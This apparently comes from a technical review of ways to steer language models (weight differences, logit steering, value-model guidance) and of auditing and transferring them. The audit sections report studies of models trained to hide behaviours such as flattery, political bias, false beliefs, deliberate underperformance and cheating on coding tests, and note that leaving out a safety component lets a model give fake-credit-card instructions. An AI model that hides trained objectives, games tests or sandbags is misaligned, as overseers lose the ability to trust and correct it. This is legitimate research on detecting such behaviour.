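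### Adapters and merged weights

A weight difference is also a component that a developer can store, scale and add back to the base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it smaller to store by freezing the original weights and training two narrow matrices whose product is the change to each large matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a width of 16, the two narrow matrices hold 0.8% as many numbers as the original. Merging a LoRA adapter or a full weight difference into the base model leaves a single network, so generation takes no more compute than with the base model alone.

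The difficulty is that a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. Adding half of a weight difference need not produce half of its effect on the logits, and two differences that work separately can interfere when added together. Averaging two trained models also halves each difference, since the result is

base weights + ½ × first difference + ½ × second difference

The published measurements show that merging reduces performance but don't isolate the cause. Liu, Guo and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by mixing the same trained and base models in two ways. Mixing weights performed worse than mixing logits, but they tested only one objective.

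Two other experiments tested Rewarded Soups, a method that trains one policy per objective and averages the policies' weights. Han and colleagues found that it did worse on their three summarisation rewards than adding value models did. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) found that it gave a worse trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than combining two separate reward models during generation. Both comparisons changed the training method as well as how objectives were combined, so interference between weights may explain only part of the difference.

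### Steering with a difference in logits

A developer can avoid merging weights by running the trained and untrained models and using the difference between their logits. The two models can be much smaller than the one they steer:

steered logits = large model's logits + w × (small trained model's logits − small base model's logits)

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives this rule by treating the difference as a reward and applying the identity from the earlier section on output distributions. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests the same rule, with w = 1, on standard benchmarks. The table shows its results for Llama 2 70B, steered by pairs of seven-billion-parameter models.

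| Test | Untrained 70B | Steered 70B | Directly trained 70B | Trained 7B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| ToxiGen (toxic responses) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 23.0% |
| CodexEval programming | 62.0% | 70.7% | 89.2% | 68.9% |
| DS-1000 programming | 43.9% | 50.6% | 67.6% | 53.6% |

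Across the general chat tests, steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untrained and directly trained models, though results varied widely by task. Steering removed toxic responses completely but closed only 53% of the gap in mathematics, and on DS-1000 the small trained model did better by itself. The small pair seems to transfer style and willingness to follow instructions more fully than skill at hard problems.

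The weight w again controls the steering strength. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, raising w from 0.2 to 2.0 with a 13-billion-parameter model made answers more truthful. The share of informative answers peaked at w = 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering led the model to decline more questions.

Logit differences can also be combined. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train one seven-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then blended the two models' logit differences at various weights. Applying the blends to a 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off between the two aims than applying them to the seven-billion-parameter one. But each difference reflects changes in soft value, so when the aims conflict, adding the differences causes the same kind of error as adding soft values.

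Running two extra models doesn't have to make generation slow. Mitchell and colleagues had the small trained model draft several tokens, then checked them with the other models. This raised the speed on one dataset from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The directly trained 70-billion-parameter model, without a drafting model, generated 9.3 tokens per second.

Xu and colleagues avoid the subtraction by training a small language model on preference pairs so that its log-probabilities serve directly as token rewards. With several objectives, the decoder uses

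π(token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) × π₁(token | prefix)^(a₁/β) × π₂(token | prefix)^(a₂/β)

where π₁ and π₂ are the reward models and a₁ and a₂ are their weights. They prove that a log-probability can represent any reward over whole responses, up to a constant for each prompt. Decoding remains approximate because it normalises the probabilities at every token. In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, this method matched reinforcement learning that required a new training run for each weighting. With a single general preference reward, a seven-billion-parameter component recovered more than 70% of DPO's gain on a 70-billion-parameter model.

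Each added objective requires running another model. *PARM* (2025) saves computation by using one reward model that adjusts to the weight the user gives each objective. *UniARM* (2026) describes this adjustment as mixing sets of parameters inside the reward model. Adding an objective that the reward model wasn't originally trained on would still require more training.

### Replacing a component and combining the two approaches

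A developer can replace one value model without retraining the others if they all estimate rewards under the base model. The new model may score on a different scale, so its weight still needs checking. The earlier method IVR is less modular because its value model estimates rewards under the guided policy, and that estimate becomes outdated when the developer changes the guidance.

A developer can also train a policy and then guide it. If training reaches the tilted distribution at β₁, and guidance uses the same reward at β₂ with exact soft values for the trained model, the result is the tilted distribution at a β given by

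1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂

Two moderate steps at β = 0.2 therefore have the same combined effect as one strong step at β = 0.1.

Mudgal and colleagues tested such a hybrid, combining DPO with blockwise selection, and it needed fewer candidates than guidance alone. DPO and guidance each contributed about half of the hybrid's KL divergence. The scorer was not trained on text from the DPO-trained model, so the result also suggests that a scorer can still work after a moderate change in the model it guides, a question that a later section examines. Removing the scorer would leave the DPO-trained model intact, but removing the effect of DPO would require the original base model.

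### What a component needs from its host

The access that a developer has to a model limits which components can steer it.

| Component | Access required |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Complete sampled responses |
| Blockwise selection | Sampled text and the ability to continue a chosen partial response |
| Token-level value guidance | Probabilities of the likely next tokens and the ability to continue from the chosen one |
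| Logit difference | The same access as token-level guidance, normally with a shared vocabulary |
| Adapter or weight difference | The weights of a model with matching dimensions |

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens.

Commercial interfaces often don't provide everything a steering method needs. When Liu, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 in 2023, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only five tokens and couldn't continue a partial response. They could therefore steer only one token at a time, so they tested the method on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the small model used for steering had been trained on articles retrieved for those same questions.

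Han and colleagues had more success with five tokens. Their one-billion-parameter value model raised GPT-3.5's success rate at calling a tool from 17.4% to 27.9% without a worked example in the prompt, in addition to the gain described earlier with one. These limits applied to one interface at the time of the experiments, and providers can change them. Before choosing a method, a developer needs to check how many token probabilities the interface returns and whether it supports partial responses.

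### Removing a component, or leaving it out

Turning off a value model restores the base model exactly. Removing a weight difference does the same if the developer has kept the base weights or a separate adapter. Removing the difference is harder after further training, because the later updates started from the changed weights and may depend on them.

Easy removal helps a developer who discovers a faulty reward, but it also makes a safety component easy to omit. If a company releases a base model and a separate safety value model, anyone with the weights can run the base model alone, which may then answer harmful requests. Liu, Guo and colleagues mixed two public versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B, one with preference training and one without, and asked how to make a fake credit card. The mixture warned against it at w = 1 but gave instructions at w = 0, which restored the version without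 preference training.

Safety training is harder to leave out if it is built into the weights and the developer doesn't release the base model, though someone with the weights can still train them further. A company that offers its model only through an interface decides whether the safety component runs on each request, so it can have the practical advantages of a modular, removable component without giving users a way to switch it off.

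## What can an auditor inspect in each approach?

An auditor of a steered model needs to answer four questions: what the reward favours, where steering changed a response, what the model would have written without it, and whether steering changed anything else. Guided decoding makes the second and third easier to answer, because the decoder calculates both the unsteered and the steered probabilities at every step. An auditor of a trained policy can make a similar comparison only with access to the original base model.

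### The record of a guided response

Suppose a user describes a wild mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat, and a value model scores how cautious the reply is likely to be. The numbers in this log are invented. The example sets β to 0.25 and has only two candidates at each step.

| Token chosen | Alternative | Base probability of chosen token | Value of chosen token | Value of alternative | Steered probability of chosen token |
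|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | 30% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 76% |
| can't | think | 40% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% |
| identify | say | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |

Steering had the largest effect at the first token and none at the third. Multiplying the token probabilities shows that it raised the chance of this three-word opening from 11% to 41%.

An auditor can see what the base model would have written by turning the value model off and generating the response again with the same random numbers. A decoder typically draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that range contains it. If "Yes" is first in the token order, it covers the range from 0 to 0.24 with steering and from 0 to 0.70 without. A draw of 0.5 gives "I" in the steered response and "Yes" in the unsteered one. After that the prefixes differ, so comparing later tokens no longer isolates the effect of steering at each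 step. Measuring the overall effect requires many responses with and without the value model.

An auditor can use the log and the decoding rule to see exactly how the value model affected each choice. The log doesn't show why "I" scored 0.8 or whether that score was correct, because the value model is an opaque neural network. Faults in the base model can also go unnoticed. If the base model tends to recommend one company's products and the value model scores text only for caution, those recommendations will appear in the log as probable tokens that steering barely changed.

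An auditor can compare the files to confirm that the base model's weights are unchanged. Responses to unrelated requests may still change, because the value model scores those too. For example, a value model trained for caution also affects replies to programming questions, so the auditor needs to test such requests with steering on and off.

### Testing a value model's scores

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the score of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct. An auditor can test this probability against completions from the base model.

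In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a leading open process reward model, using solutions from six language models. They grouped prefixes with similar scores and averaged the differences between each group's average score and its actual success rate, weighted by group size. This calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500 and between 0.24 and 0.51 on harder AIME problems. Most of the error came from scores that were too high. Retraining the reward model's output layer on completion results cut the worst error from 0.51 to 0.07.

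The scorer makes errors partly because its input doesn't identify the model that will finish the solution. Llama 3.2 1B solved 23% of MATH500 problems in one attempt and a 7B Qwen model solved 80%, so a single score for an unstarted problem can't be right for both.

Calibration errors matter more for token-level guidance than for best-of-N. Best-of-N needs only the correct ranking, as Park and colleagues point out. Token-level guidance also depends on the size of the differences between scores, and doubling those differences has the same effect as halving β.

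A low average error can also be misleading. A scorer that gave every prefix the average success rate would have no calibration error but would be useless for steering. After retraining, the scorer had an error of 0.004 for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME, but the model solved 0.4% of those problems, so predicting failure was nearly always right. Weighting each score range equally, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also does, raised the error to 0.13. An auditor should therefore check calibration across the score range and the ranking of candidates that share a prefix.

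### Finding out what the reward favours

An accurate value model reproduces the faults of its reward, so an auditor also needs to examine the reward model. The auditor can test the reward model used in policy training in the same way if the developer has kept it.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in a reward model using only its inputs and outputs. A language model suggested features that might raise the score, and other models rewrote responses to add or remove each one. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred it and a separate judge model did not.

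The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases in a leading open reward model, 10 of which were confirmed on new prompts. The reward model often gave higher scores to responses with extra spaces between words. For questions about invented events, adding false details to a response raised its score by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time.

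The search can miss biases. In a test with planted biases, it was less likely to suggest features that appeared in almost all or almost none of the sampled responses. Wang and colleagues also note that a trained model may never learn a bias the search finds, because the base model may rarely write text that triggers it.

An auditor with access to the reward model's internal activations can sometimes locate a bias as well as detect it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, all of which scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". They measured the average difference in activations between hedged and direct answers, and removing that component from the activations reduced the bias. The same method worked for biases about length and answer position, but less well for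 sycophancy and for preferences for particular models' writing styles, which did not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

Written explanations of a score need testing too, because they can sound plausible and still fail to predict how the score changes. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one response to another. They checked each explanation by adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. Only 38–48% of the explanations passed both checks, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's.

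Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a small number of active features that people can try to label. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features, and *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in an existing reward model. Building in the autoencoder makes scores traceable, but checking whether a feature's label is accurate requires a separate test like the one by He and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that their early attempts to find biases with sparse autoencoders were less successful than their search.

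### Comparing a trained model with its base

For a trained policy, the equivalent of the step log is the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's for each token. Summing these log ratios over a response and multiplying by β gives a reward, up to a constant for each prompt, as derived earlier. This reward matches the developer's only if training reached the optimum.

The reward for a single token is harder to recover. Rafailov and colleagues show that a token's log ratio, multiplied by β, combines any immediate reward with the change in expected future reward. Suppose training rewards replies that end with a safety warning. An early "However" might have the largest log ratio because it makes a warning likely, even though the word itself received no reward. Without knowing when the reward was given, an auditor can't separate the two.

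*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests reward recovery with a planted preference for the keyword "AI". On 1,000 pairs of similar responses, the reward model scored the version with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. The reward recovered from a DPO-trained model was higher for that version 74.4% of the time, so the log ratios preserved the bias almost completely. However, the researchers already knew which word to test.

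Log ratios also show where training changed a response. In the RL-REPLACE experiment described earlier, about 4% of the tokens accounted for most of the trained model's gain in mathematics.

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can compare the original and trained models on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web pages, finds the 100 tokens whose logits training raised most at each position, and counts which tokens appear most often. The paper tests this on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they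 matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list would have to infer the beliefs from the tokens, which is harder.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the models' internal activations instead. They average the difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts, translate it into related words, and add it to the trained model's activations to exaggerate what training changed. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to identify what each of 33 models had been trained for. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

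That success rate applies to training on a single narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens with logit differences than with the activation method at every mixture they tested, so logit differences may work better when training is more varied.

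An auditor can also compare what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's descriptions of behavioural differences were about as good as those from a sparse autoencoder.

All these comparisons show only what training changed, so they miss any tendency of the base model that training left unchanged. The guided-decoding log misses such tendencies too.

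### Searching for hidden behaviour

An audit of the trained model alone can find tendencies from any stage of training, but detection rates are lower. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and an audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

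The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that generated many passages of plain text for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but lowered it by about four percentage points on the group that was hardest to audit. Across all tools, agents succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of that group.

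Useful evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the auditing agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. Kocher and colleagues describe another in which auditors looked for models that deliberately performed badly on some tests, and classified only one of five models correctly.

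The models in AuditBench learned their hidden behaviours from example conversations or documents, not through policy gradients, so detection rates may differ for behaviour learned from a reward. The benchmark is also relevant to guided decoding, because a frozen base model can have hidden behaviours too.

### Value estimates inside the model

A language model can contain value estimates even without a separate value model. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly. The predictions were almost as good with fewer than 1% of the activation coordinates, which they call neurons, as with the full set.

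They then set the most predictive 1% of neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while zeroing the same number of random neurons changed it by less than two points. In one layer, zeroing the predictive neurons also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% but had little effect on two tests of factual recall.

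These neurons could let an auditor monitor a trained policy's chance of success without a separate value model. The removal experiments don't prove that the model uses them as value estimates. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt reasoning even if they don't encode value estimates. Predicting whether an answer will be correct also doesn't reveal what training rewarded.

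### What access each audit needs

| Audit | Access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Step log and replay | Base model's probabilities, value scores and decoder settings | Follows from the decoding rule |
| Value-model calibration | Value scores, completions from the base model and a way to check answers | Tested in mathematics |
| Search for reward biases | Reward model's scores | 10 of 17 candidates confirmed |
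| Reward recovered from log ratios | Both models' token probabilities, and β for the scale | Derived mathematically; tested on a planted keyword bias |
| Logit comparison | Both models' logits and normally a shared vocabulary | Clues to at least a third of 52 planted beliefs |
| Activation comparison | Both models' weights | 91% success after narrow training; little or no trace after chat training |
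| Investigation by chat | Trained model only | 35.5% success on planted behaviours |

If a developer releases only the trained model, auditors can't make most comparisons with the model it was trained from. An earlier version may be an adequate substitute. Minder and colleagues took models trained on false facts and compared them with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model they were trained from. An agent using these comparisons identified the false facts about as well as it did with the chat model, although the test covered only five sets of facts and two model families.

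None of the audits in the table requires the training data, but the data could help an auditor check whether preference pairs favour a suspicious feature, or whether a value model was trained on text like the prefixes it now scores. These benefits are inferred from how training works, and the experiments above did not measure them.

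## Does the steering survive a change of base model?

Developers often replace a base model but still want the behaviour its steering component produced, and reusing that component could save a new round of training. An old value model helps a new base model if the same choices lead both models to success. An old weight difference helps if the two models have the same architecture and closely related weights. When these conditions fail, either component can make the new model worse than no steering would.

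### Why a value depends on the model that finishes the text

The correct value of a prefix depends on which model will finish it, so it can change when the base model changes, even though a reward model gives a finished text the same score whichever model wrote it.

Suppose the old and new base models both start half their solutions with "Let", which leads to algebra, and half with "Draw", which leads to geometry, but the models have different strengths.

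| First token | Success under the old model | Success under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Let | 80% | 60% |
| Draw | 40% | 90% |

With β = 0.2, a value model trained for the old base model multiplies the odds of "Let" over "Draw" by exp(0.4/0.2), or 7.4, so the decoder picks "Let" 88% of the time. If the base model then finishes without further guidance, this raises the old model's success rate from 60% to 75% but lowers the new model's from 75% to about 64%. Re-estimating the value model for the new base model makes the decoder pick "Draw" 82% of the time and raises the new model's success rate to about 85%.

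The mistake does more damage when the steering is stronger. At β = 0.1, the old value model lowers the new model's success rate to 61%, compared with 72% at β = 1. Guidance by soft value would do less damage at β = 0.2, with a success rate of 70%, because it changes the odds less. But the soft value also depends on the base model.

The guidance depends only on the differences between the candidates' estimated values. If the new model succeeded 90% of the time after "Let" and 50% after "Draw", every old estimate would be 10 points too low, but the guidance would still be exactly right. An old value model may therefore work well with a new base model that is better at everything, but it may not work well with one that has different strengths. The estimates also depend less on the base model towards the end of a response, because it has less text left to write.

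Logit differences have the same weakness, because each token's log ratio depends on soft values under the old base model. These soft values cancel when the log ratios are summed over a whole response, so an old pair of models can still rank a new model's finished responses if the original training came close to the optimum.

### Old value models on new base models

To learn how often a production system would need to retrain its value model, Mudgal and colleagues trained one for PaLM 2-XXS and used it unchanged to lengthen replies from PaLM 2-S and to make replies from PaLM 2-XS more helpful and harmless. In both tests it performed about as well as best-of-N, the strongest alternative. Best-of-N is a demanding comparison because it ranks finished replies, so changing the base model doesn't weaken it. In the text describing the experiment, they don't state whether the value model reweighted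 tokens or chose among blocks.

Liu and colleagues' iterative method, IVR, also transferred between model sizes. Its value model learned from text generated by a three-billion-parameter Llama model, then guided Llama models of three sizes by choosing among blocks of text.

| Base model | Average reward, unguided | Average reward, guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −7.7 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
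| 3 billion (source of the training text) | 1.6 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7 | 20.4 | 12.8 |

The gain was at least as large on the larger model as on the one that supplied the training text. But the table doesn't include value models retrained for the other two sizes, so we can't tell from it how much reward was lost in the transfer. A value model trained on the new model's own text isn't always better, as the earlier jailbreak test showed, though the difference for the safety-trained model in that test was only about three of 200 prompts.

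In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) directly measured the loss from changing the base model by comparing the old value model with a new one. They trained a value model for Qwen3-8B on programming problems, changed Qwen3-8B with two rounds of a GRPO-based method, and trained a new value model for the changed version. They then used each value model to guide a tree search that adds one line of code at a time.

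| Set-up | APPS-500 | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 11.8% | 41.8% |
| Original model with its value model | 41.5% | 47.1% |
| Updated model alone | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Updated model with the old value model | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| Updated model with a new value model | 64.2% | 50.6% |

On APPS-500, a set of 500 programming problems, the old value model raised the score by 6.5 points and the new one by 7.7, a difference of only six problems. On BigCodeBench, the gains were two and three points. The search also uses the value model to choose among finished programs, where it matters much less which model wrote the code, so the guidance of unfinished programs may have suffered more than these totals suggest.

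### Crossing from one model family to another

Steering appears to lose more of its benefit when the new base model comes from a different family. *PRM-BAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a value model on solutions from two Qwen vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and used it to choose among blocks of 30 tokens. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B on four benchmarks from 53.8% to 62.4%. InternVL2-8B, whose family was absent from the training data, rose only from 53.9% to 56.9%.

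Qwen2-VL-7B had an advantage because it supplied some of the training text, but two smaller models that supplied none show a similar pattern. A two-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11.3 points and an InternVL model of the same size gained 7.5, from nearly equal starting scores. Hu and colleagues attribute InternVL's smaller gains to its different writing style.

Within the Qwen family, the source of the value model's training text made a small difference to accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 62.3% with a value model trained on its own text and 61.1% with one trained on text from its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training on both sources gave 62.4%. A team that expects to change base models could therefore train the value model on text from several of them, apparently with little loss of accuracy.

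Other work tries to limit the mismatch or make the value model less sensitive to it. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) keeps each new policy close to the previous one, because the scorer learned from the previous policy's text. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares an ordinary critic, which outputs a number, with a generative critic. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower on familiar problems and more than 50% lower on AIME 2024, which was less familiar. That comparison changed the problems, not the base model. The generative critic also remained more reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point.

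### Advice instead of scores

A separate component can also steer a model by writing advice. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter critic to read an agent's work so far and suggest what to do next. The critic is a policy rather than a value function, because it produces text and learns through a variant of GRPO. Its reward depends on whether a frozen Qwen3-4B agent then completes the task. Polezhaev and colleagues trained one critic for questions with supplied passages and another for questions that require searching Wikipedia, then used both with agents that were not involved in the training.

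| Agent | Supplied passages, alone | With critic | Wikipedia search, alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6% | 46.9% | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 41.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 55.9% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 51.0% | 20.1% | 26.3% |

The three new agents each gained at most about 60% of what Qwen3-4B did. With Wikipedia search, the two larger Qwen models gained less than one point, well within the margin of error. Kimi K3, the only agent outside the Qwen family, gained at least as much as Qwen3.8-27B in both settings.

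On DeepDive, a web-search benchmark, the critic trained with supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. The standard errors are 1.6 and 3.2 points, so the drop could be due to chance. It could also be due to a mismatch between the advice and the agent's habits, since good advice, like a good value estimate, depends on what the base model would otherwise do. Polezhaev and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B tends to stop searching too early and does best when told to look for more evidence, while Qwen3.8-27B tends to continue after it has found the answer and does best when told to stop.

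The transfer tests differ in how far the new model is from the old one and in how the component steers it.

| Test | Change of base model | How the component steers |
|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | Other sizes, same family | Not stated |
| Liu and colleagues | Other sizes, same family | Chooses blocks |
| Zhoubian and colleagues | Same model after more training | Chooses lines of code |
| Hu and colleagues | Other sizes and another family | Chooses 30-token blocks |
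| Polezhaev and colleagues | Other sizes and another family | Writes advice |

None of these results shows an old value model successfully adjusting single-token probabilities for a model from another family. The tests with blocks are less demanding, because blocks are probably easier to rank than single tokens.

### A value model that knows which model it is scoring

The value model in *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes as input a record of 256 earlier problems, including whether the current policy solved each one, and predicts the policy's chance of solving a new problem. When the policy changes, a developer updates the record instead of retraining the value model.

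One test used checkpoints from three GRPO training runs and problems absent from the value model's training data. Given one problem that the policy could usually solve and one that it usually couldn't, the value model ranked them correctly 69–71% of the time. An ordinary value model retrained at every step did so 51–56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. So far, the method can score only a prompt, before the response begins. It can help decide which of several models should answer a question, but it can't yet guide the writing of the answer.

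### When two models use different tokens

A new base model may also split text into different tokens. For example, "unfortunately" might be a single token in one vocabulary but two tokens, "un" and "fortunately", in another. Each output of a Q-type value network could then correspond to an unrelated token in the new vocabulary.

A V-type network can avoid this problem by converting the prefix and each candidate back to text, then encoding them with its own tokeniser. But some candidates will end mid-word, and the network may have been trained on few such fragments. Longer blocks reduce this difficulty because only the end of each block can be a fragment. Components that process finished responses or exchange written advice avoid it altogether.

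*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) guides the base model at every token by translating between the reward model's vocabulary and the base model's. The reward model is a small language model that gives a probability to each possible next token. The decoder converts the most probable tokens to text, encodes that text with the base model's tokeniser and carries the probabilities over. This works well for tokens in both vocabularies, but it is only approximate for a word that the base model splits, because the first piece could also begin other words, as "un" begins "until".

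A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 27.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-VL2 about as much as it improved the LLaVA models used in the main experiments. The method builds its preference pairs from the target model's own responses, so this result is more direct evidence for the translation step than for reusing an old component.

Byte-level sampling also avoids the mismatch, but accurate conversion from tokens to bytes is slow. In *Transducing Language Models* (2026), reducing the average error per byte by a factor of 70 slowed a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 84 to 12 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes per English token, that is about three tokens per second.

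### Moving a weight difference to a new base model

Mudgal and colleagues point out that PPO, DPO and IPO would have needed retraining before they could take part in the PaLM 2 transfer tests. That is true of a trained model as a whole, because its weights include the old base model. But a developer can subtract the old base model and add what remains to the new one:

new steered model = new base weights + (old trained weights − old base weights)

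In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) transferred weight differences in both directions between the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1, using differences from Meta's own instruction-trained models. In the table, GPQA tests difficult science questions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

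| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 66.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 79.8% | 29.9% | 32.6% | 65.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5% | 50.3% | 31.3% | 72.9% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6% | 17.3% | 22.3% | 66.7% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 difference | 82.8% | 44.7% | 25.9% | 70.0% | 76.6% |
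| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1% | 28.8% | 31.5% | 64.9% | 76.6% |

The ability to follow instructions transferred almost completely, without new training. On MATH, the results depended mainly on the training that produced the weight difference. Llama 3.1 with the older difference scored 29.9%, close to Llama 3.0 Instruct and far below Llama 3.1 Instruct. A developer who reuses an old difference therefore does not benefit from later improvements to the training method.

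The same approach can transfer a specialisation to a newer model. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish examples and added the resulting difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. For Sinhala, the score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the Sinhala-trained Llama 3.0 Instruct.

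Meta's instruction training combines several methods, so the Llama results don't isolate the effect of policy gradients. Lin and colleagues also report successfully transferring updates from supervised training, DPO and GRPO between versions of two other model families, OLMo and Tülu.

### When the transfer does harm

To find out when a transfer fails, Lin and colleagues trained each of five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B on the same mathematics examples, using supervised training rather than policy gradients. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from the general first stage of pretraining, and 4 and 5 from a second stage with better data and more science and mathematics. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after adding each checkpoint's weight difference to the others.

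| Difference added | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| From checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| From checkpoint 2 | 19.0% | – | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| From checkpoint 3 | 14.3% | 25.0% | – | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| From checkpoint 4 | 11.8% | 18.0% | 22.6% | – | 77.1% |
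| From checkpoint 5 | 11.9% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 72.9% | – |
| Direct training instead | 45.1% | 50.7% | 60.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

Moving the difference from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5 worked slightly better than training checkpoint 5 directly. Adding checkpoint 1's difference to checkpoint 4 lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 27.5%, even though the architecture, training examples and task were the same. Closeness between checkpoints wasn't enough by itself, since checkpoint 3 gained from the differences of checkpoints 1 and 2 but remained at least 20 points below direct training. Lin and colleagues suggest that a base model must already be fairly capable to make good use of a transferred difference.

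Two conditions explain much of this pattern. The first is a shared architecture. A weight difference can be added to another model only if every weight matrix has the same dimensions in both, so a difference from an 8-billion-parameter model can't be added to a 70-billion-parameter one. The vocabulary must match too, because each row of the embedding matrix belongs to a particular token.

The second condition is that corresponding weights do similar jobs. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, but a weight difference made for the original order would then alter the wrong neurons. Researchers often check how well two models correspond by mixing their weights:

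mixed weights = (1 − a) × first model + a × second model

If performance stays good for every a between 0 and 1, the models are linearly connected. Lin and colleagues conclude from the OLMo results that transfer works best between models in the same linearly connected region.

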